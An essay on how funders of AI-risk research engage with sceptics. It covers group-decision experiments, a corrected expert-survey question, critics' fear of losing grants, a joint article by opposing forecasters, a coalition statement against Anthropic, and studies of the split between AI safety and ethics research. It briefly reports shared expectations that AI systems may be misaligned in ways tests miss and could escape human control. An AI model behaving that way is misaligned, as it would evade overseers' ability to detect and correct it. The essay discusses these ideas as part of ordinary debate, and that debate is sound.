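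Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey found something similar when they put 201 employees and managers into groups of three. In some groups all three members favoured the same option at the start, and in others they disagreed. Some groups of each kind used devil's advocacy. The researchers measured whether the groups looked mainly for information that supported the option they preferred. Real disagreement did more to prevent this than devil's advocacy.

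These were short exercises on unfamiliar decisions, and a devil's advocate with six months and a research budget might do better. An assigned critic can also catch factual mistakes, even if the critic doesn't inspire colleagues. But the exercise could make staff more confident without making them more likely to be right. Staff who spend an afternoon defeating a colleague's half-hearted case against AI risk may think they have engaged with the sceptics.

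The experiments suggest looking first for employees who already disagree. Open Philanthropy seems to have had some, since its contest judges' estimates ranged from 5% to 50%. But even the lowest was ten times what Garfinkel and Aschenbrenner had each estimated for a related question in 2021. Recruiting people from varied backgrounds may not widen the range much either. *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Behavioral Scientist's interview with Nemeth, says that demographic diversity does not guarantee diversity of opinion.

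### A correction that nobody paid for

In 2025 two members of the public, who had no prize, commission or assigned role, got the Forecasting Research Institute to correct a report. The report came from the institute's panel of AI experts, the project that an earlier forum post had criticised for its wording. According to the report, the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world would most closely match a "rapid" scenario of AI progress by 2030.

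Yarrow Bouchard noticed that the survey had not asked experts how likely they thought rapid progress was. As titotal, a blogger who took up the criticism, explains, it asked them to predict what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" in 2030. Suppose an expert believes there is a 23% chance of rapid progress, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it wrongly if it does not. On average, the expert should expect 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36% of the panel, to choose it. Under the same assumptions, an expert who answered 23% would believe that rapid progress had only about a 4% chance.

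Nobody knows how many respondents did this calculation. At least one, a superforecaster, admitted misreading the question, and titotal suspects many others did too. The published 23% could therefore mix answers to different questions.

The institute corrected the wording in three places. Ezra Karger defended the original question, saying that researchers will be able to check the answers in 2030, whereas people may never agree on how rapid progress was. He also said the error had no large effect on the report's five main findings, and titotal accepted that it concerned only one of 18 questions. But that question was one of the few about AI progress in general, and the institute had cited it twice when introducing the report.

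The critics succeeded because they found a specific mistake that anyone could verify by comparing two sentences. The institute could admit the mistake without changing its views on AI. Bouchard also complained that the survey's "slow" scenario, in which household robots can load a dishwasher by 2030, was already so fast that it might have pushed people's answers upwards. That objection may be more important, but comparing sentences can't settle it.

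Even the simple correction took persistence. The institute quickly accepted one of Bouchard's points about the wording, but several attempts to explain the larger error failed. Bouchard then handed the matter to titotal, expecting titotal's reputation and knowledge of mathematics to be more convincing. A critic with a correct objection but no well-known ally might have given up.

### Criticism and the fear of losing grants

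Unlike Bouchard and titotal, who were not asking the institute for money, academics who study existential risk often depend on a handful of funders, and criticising those funders' ideas can feel dangerous. In December 2021 Carla Zoe Cremer of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Luke Kemp of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk published *Democratising Risk*, which criticised the assumptions and methods behind much of their own field. In an accompanying post on the Effective Altruism Forum, they wrote that senior scholars had privately warned them that criticising central figures in effective altruism could make it impossible to get money from funders such as Open Philanthropy. They said they did not know whether the warnings were justified, but they described losing friends and collaborators in disputes over whether to publish.

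Two people with influence over such grants replied publicly. Beckstead wrote that the paper would not count against its authors or their institutions in any funding decision he made. Karnofsky agreed, said he was glad they had published it, and added that whoever had issued the warnings did not speak for Open Philanthropy.

These replies were worth making, and there is some evidence that disagreement did not end a career. In 2021 Aschenbrenner gave Open Philanthropy an estimate of AI risk that was a tenth of its own analyst's, and by September 2022 he was a researcher at the Future Fund. But he accepted the report's framework and argued about the probabilities. Cremer and Kemp attacked the framework, as do Bender and other critics who refuse to take part.

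A funder's assurance also can't remove the problem, because the warnings came from colleagues, not from the funder. A young researcher warned by a senior scholar may drop a paper without anyone at Open Philanthropy knowing it existed. Rejected applicants rarely learn the real reason, so someone who publishes a critique and is then denied a grant can't tell whether the two are connected. Outsiders can't check either, because Cremer and Kemp did not name the people who warned them. Some of those people may simply have thought the paper was weak and expected funders to agree.

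The same fear could affect all the criticism that funders buy. Open Philanthropy kept its contest judges anonymous but hid entrants' names only in the first round, which just screened out entries that were not in good faith. It also encouraged entrants to post their work publicly. Someone who hoped for a grant from the judges' employer could enter a careful essay about probabilities at little risk, but had less reason to enter one arguing that the whole programme was misconceived. Letting entrants stay anonymous until the end would be an easy improvement, but it would not help critics whose style or subject is recognisable. They might be safer with a standing grant that the funder has agreed in advance not to withdraw.

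## Meeting critics and working with them

Critics and worried researchers also meet outside prize contests and experiments. Like the experiments, these meetings involve only people who chose to take part, but they show what happens when a critic attends.

### A sceptic at an AI risk conference

Eryk Salvaggio, an artist and AI researcher, thinks the evidence that AGI is approaching is flimsy. In *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, Salvaggio (2025) compares attending a conference on the dangers of AGI to sitting through a service in someone else's church. He found the people friendly and well-meaning, and he rejects the idea that they are frauds. But believers made him feel that his doubts came from a lack of imagination, ignorance of the latest systems or even a lack of empathy.

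Salvaggio does not name the conference or say who paid for it or how the organisers chose speakers, so readers cannot tell whether he was invited as a critic or simply attended. His essay also draws on other policy discussions, so it is better evidence of how a sceptic can feel in this community than of how any one funder treats sceptics.

He says that in the policy and legal conversations he has joined, people who raise doubts about AGI apologise for sounding like sceptics and insist that they are not. He thinks the apology gives them credibility with the group. If this is common, a funder who counts only people who call themselves sceptics will get too low a number.

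Salvaggio also found it hard to raise the subjects he cares about. Policy specialists have developed a shared vocabulary, including "safety" and "responsibility", that lets believers and doubters work together without settling whether AGI is coming. Anyone who talks about corporate power instead comes across as political and as an outsider. Salvaggio thinks AI policy should learn from cases like the Chevrolet Corvair, whose design had advanced faster than its safety. The car led companies to change how they built cars. But he thinks nobody at an AGI conference wants to discuss such cases.

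He wants sceptics included in the discussion because he thinks belief in AGI is itself dangerous. People who expect today's systems to become superhuman within six to ten years may trust those systems with work they cannot do reliably. When experts call a system that has failed "deceptive", they make the product sound more powerful and draw attention away from the company's choices.

This argument is about the effects of talking about AI risk, so it mostly doesn't address whether the risk is real. Salvaggio's evidence against AGI is weaker. He suggests that many apparent improvements are tricks of presentation, which is hard to believe now that AI systems have solved long-standing problems in mathematics. His worry about misplaced trust does not depend on that claim, because a very capable system can still fail where its users don't expect it to.

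He attended, listened and published his objections, but he does not describe and answer any particular speaker's argument for AI risk. Attending a conference is not enough to count as engaging with the arguments, and a full programme may give a sceptic little chance to do more.

### Opponents who wrote an article together

Two groups with very different expectations of AI made more progress by writing together. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems automate AI research and soon transform the world. The same month, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in the essay *AI as Normal Technology* that AI would spread gradually, as electricity and the internet did.

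At first they argued in separate pieces. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six claims in the essay, including that people can manage the risk by controlling AI systems without aligning them. Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* has a section on why a "middle ground" between the two views is hard to find.

In November 2025 they nevertheless published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in Asterisk. It grew out of a two-day workshop that July at CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University. Larsen, Kapoor and the computer security researcher Nicholas Carlini looked there for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. Carlini wrote a first draft based on his conversations with both sides, and the others rewrote it until each was satisfied that it represented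 their views.

The article lists 11 points of agreement and, under many of them, what remains in dispute. The table shows the points of agreement most closely related to AI risk. "Strong AGI" means AI that can do virtually everything at least as well as the best humans, but faster and more cheaply.

| Both sides agree | They still disagree about |
|---|---|
| Strong AGI would transform the world if it arrived within a decade | When it will arrive. The *AI 2027* group gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years |
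| AI may beat human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 | How much benchmark scores reveal about real work |
| Nobody has solved alignment, and people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned | Whether other controls would still work on AI far more capable than humans |
| Rapid, secret improvement in AI abilities would be dangerous | Whether automating AI research would cause such a leap, or would stall for lack of real-world data |

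They also agreed on several policies, such as independent audits, stronger protection for whistleblowers and keeping AI systems from controlling critical infrastructure on their own.

Some of this agreement was easy for both sides, because their definition of strong AGI makes it almost true by definition that its arrival would not be normal. The agreement about alignment is more substantial. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI systems will continue to be misaligned on the current path, often in ways that tests miss, and that nobody should give such systems enough power to cause a catastrophe. A funder could support a good deal of safety research on that basis alone. In terms of Thorstad's six claims, the remaining dispute is mainly about how soon anyone can build very powerful agents and whether people could contain misaligned ones.

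The two sides' short-term predictions overlap, and if both expect roughly the same things to happen by 2029, those events cannot show which side is right. The Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration had a similar difficulty, since the answers to even its best questions for 2030 would have closed little of the gap between the two groups.

An event that neither side expected could be more informative. Both sides thought AI systems would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, a forecast that already looks too cautious if mathematics counts as science. Narayanan and Kapoor have written that their thesis is more likely to be mistaken if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the work of building better AI systems. A funder could watch for that and discuss it with them. The two sides said they were working together on measures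 that would distinguish their predictions sooner.

The method probably helped, because nobody could win, there was no audience to impress, and an intermediary wrote the draft that both sides corrected. But all the participants had published their views and wanted to discuss them, so their success is weak evidence about researchers who ignore emails about AI risk.

### One statement, many reasons for signing it

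On 18 November 2026, the day before shares in the AI company Anthropic began trading, a much larger and more varied group endorsed *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The statement says the company warns that self-improving AI could escape human control, "yet races to build it first". It also accuses Anthropic of weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for "self-serving regulation", and concludes that it "is not a safe AI company". The statement had more than 1,000 signatories within a week, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*.

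The signers include several people who have doubted or criticised the case for AI risk, among them Pinker, Marcus and Émile Torres. Dietterich, who declined the AI Impacts survey, also signed. So did Soares, Tegmark and Yampolskiy, who are among the people most worried about extinction, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, the non-profit that organised the statement. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him saying that the coalition's members "disagree on almost everything".

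People could sign the sentence without engaging with the arguments for AI risk. A signer who believes that self-improving AI could escape control can object that Anthropic is building it, while one who thinks this warning is nonsense can object that the company uses it to attract investors and staff.

The phrase "self-serving regulation" is even more open to different readings. Constantin reports that the Center for AI Safety accuses Anthropic of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills. An opponent of regulation could read the phrase as nearly the opposite complaint, that the company wants rules that would burden its competitors. We can't tell from the list of names which reading each signer had in mind. The signers may not all have endorsed the same accusations, so their variety adds less weight to those accusations than it first appears to.

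The Center for AI Safety's announcement, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), describes the centre as having "joined" a "rare coalition". But the centre led the effort, so the coalition is better evidence of skilful organising than of opponents coming together on their own.

The signatures are relevant to the principled-refusal hypothesis. Pinker and Torres were both willing to appear on a list with the president of MIRI, in a campaign run by an organisation that warns of extinction. Neither seems to refuse all association with worried researchers, at least when they share an opponent. Asking them to examine each other's arguments would be more demanding. A funder could begin by asking a range of signers whether they think self-improving AI could escape human control, and why.

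### How separate the two communities are

Researchers in AI ethics, the usual name for the study of AI's present harms, seldom write papers with AI safety researchers. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) analysed 6,442 papers published at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one community, which they interpret as a "schism".

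Roytburg and Miller's method guarantees part of this result. They labelled each paper by counting keywords from the two fields, then labelled each author by adding up the counts from that author's papers. An author is "pure safety" only if all their papers are. A pure safety author and a pure ethics author therefore cannot have written a paper together, because the shared paper would have changed at least one of their labels. Roytburg and Miller compared their findings with networks whose labels they had shuffled at random, but shuffling also breaks the link between authors' labels and their papers, so it does not correct for this effect.

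Many researchers also work across the boundary. The study found that 51% of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers had a mixed record. This is a generous measure of overlap, since some of them may count because of a single paper that used a few words from each field, but it still fits poorly with the picture of two closed camps.

The evidence that a handful of people connect the two communities is limited. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest co-author chains between the two groups, compared with 53% in the shuffled networks. Most of the concentration therefore reflects how co-authorship generally works, with a few prolific people linking everyone else. Removing the 100 best-connected authors cut the top 1%'s share to zero, but it did the same in the shuffled networks. After the removal, the top 5% of authors still lay on 82% of the chains.

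The share of researcher pairs connected by a short chain is a better sign of real separation between the fields. Chains of five steps or fewer connected 16.9% of pairs with one author from each field, compared with the 21.5% expected if the labels were random, which is a real but modest gap.

Co-authorship is also a weak measure of attitudes, since two people can read and respect each other's work without writing a paper together. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) looked at what researchers in each field write about the other. They collected 3,555 papers and had a language model score how far each one engaged with the other field and combined ideas from both. They then sorted the 3,536 papers with available texts into four groups.

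| Group | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | 3,373 | 95.4% |
| Coexistence, with the fields sharing space but working separately | 72 | 2.0% |
| Critical bridging, which faces disagreements and looks for joint work | 59 | 1.7% |
| Radical confrontation, which tries to discredit the other side | 32 | 0.9% |

The 95.4% is easy to mistake for a rate of refusal. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, but a paper gets the lowest engagement score if it never mentions the other field. Someone who writes about a new way to inspect neural networks has no particular reason to discuss bias in hiring software, and leaving it out is not a refusal. The smaller groups are more informative because their papers do discuss the other field. Among these, bridging papers outnumber hostile ones by nearly two to one. Much of the hostility may appear in essays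 and on social media, which the study did not cover.

Experts interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) thought social scientists and AI safety researchers had similar goals, and described the barrier between them as access to people and knowledge. One found it hard to connect specialists in how people use AI with the researchers who wanted their help. Another thought social scientists should approach AI safety researchers instead of waiting for an invitation. People who agree to such interviews are probably more open to cooperation than their colleagues, but their accounts suggest that a lack of introductions partly explains the separation.

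There are real disagreements too. Besides the complaint that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, Roytburg and Miller describe an objection to AI ethics, which is that engineers may find demands for "justice" or "inclusivity" too vague to build into an AI system. A safety researcher who agrees can ignore AI ethics without being hostile to it, much as a sceptic can ignore AI risk.

Neither study measures the gap between believers and sceptics. Many AI ethics researchers have no view on AI risk, and sceptics such as LeCun and Thorstad do not clearly belong to either field. A funder that built good relations with AI ethics researchers would meet more people who think its priorities are wrong, but not necessarily anyone who can explain where the argument for AI risk fails.

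### Complaints that worried researchers ignore critics

Critics have a complaint similar to Open Philanthropy's. They say that funders and worried researchers do not listen to them. Salvaggio felt like an outsider, Garfinkel received little reply to his criticisms, and Thorstad could not persuade Open Philanthropy to add outside specialists to its judging panel. These experiences differ from being refused a meeting. Thorstad, for example, had already written a review for Open Philanthropy, which published it.

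Documented cases of a researcher worried about AI risk turning down a sceptic's invitation are hard to find. This is weak evidence that such refusals are rare, because critics seldom publicise unanswered emails. Worried researchers have accepted some invitations to argue in public. Bengio and Tegmark debated LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, and Soares answered Kestin's counterarguments at Harvard.

Some AI safety researchers also look for doubters. The blog post *AI Safety* (2024) describes a conversation with two of them, Jeffrey Ladish and Eli Tyre, who had publicly offered to talk for 30 to 60 minutes with people who had heard some of the arguments but did not see how AI could take control from humanity. They planned to explain their reasons first, then take questions and objections. This format suits someone who has never studied the question, but a critic with a developed objection might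 spend much of the conversation hearing familiar arguments, and would learn little about whether their hosts could change their minds.

Worried researchers can also shut critics out without meaning to. Campos and Schiff trace the culture of AI risk philanthropy partly to LessWrong and a set of essays by Yudkowsky. People in this culture value systematic, quantitative reasoning and have demanding standards for productive discussion. These habits can make it easier to find errors in a calculation, but someone who thinks it is a mistake to put any probability on extinction may seem to be falling short of the standards when they actually disagree with them. Schukraft had a similar worry about the judges of Open Philanthropy's contest.

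### Money for people who disagree

A critic on a long-term salary would have more time to learn the arguments than one who enters a contest or attends a conference. No funder of AI risk work seems to run a permanent programme for researchers who doubt the risk. Public accounts of critics refusing such funding are also hard to find, perhaps because few have been offered any.

Open Philanthropy has nevertheless funded hundreds of people who disagreed with fundamental premises of its work on global catastrophes, according to a member of its AI governance staff in late 2024. The staff member said that some of them doubted that AI posed a risk on that scale, but did not say how many.

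A funder can support a sceptic without paying them to develop their disagreement. For example, a sceptic with a grant to measure AI progress may do excellent work and never write about why they doubt the risk. The staff member pointed out that several grantees regularly criticise leading AI companies, but much of that criticism comes from people who think the companies take AI risk too lightly, so it does not test whether the risk is real.

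The staff member also described limits on what Open Philanthropy could fund. It declined most proposals, often because another donor was better placed to support them, and outsiders usually guessed its reasons wrongly. It recommended grants for its largest partner, the foundation Good Ventures, to make, and advised more than 20 other donors, each with its own preferences. Good Ventures, for instance, had indicated that it was not the right funder for some right-of-centre work on AI policy, so Open Philanthropy's staff recommended such projects to other donors. Staff also said that good proposals were scarcer than money.

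A critic who joined the discussion was less reassured. He thought the other donors turned down most of what Open Philanthropy recommended to them, and that an applicant who publicly criticised Good Ventures or its founder might be less likely to get a grant. The second claim was his best guess, and he gave no example. But it shows a gap in the promises that Karnofsky and Beckstead had made to Cremer and Kemp, because grant-making staff can promise not to hold criticism against an applicant, but they can't promise that a donor with the final say won't.

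Open Philanthropy's funding of the Forecasting Research Institute after the 2022 tournament may be the closest thing to ongoing support for a challenge to its views. But the institute studies disagreements about AI risk and has no commitment to either side. The grants would not pay a sceptical machine learning researcher to spend two years working out where the argument goes wrong.
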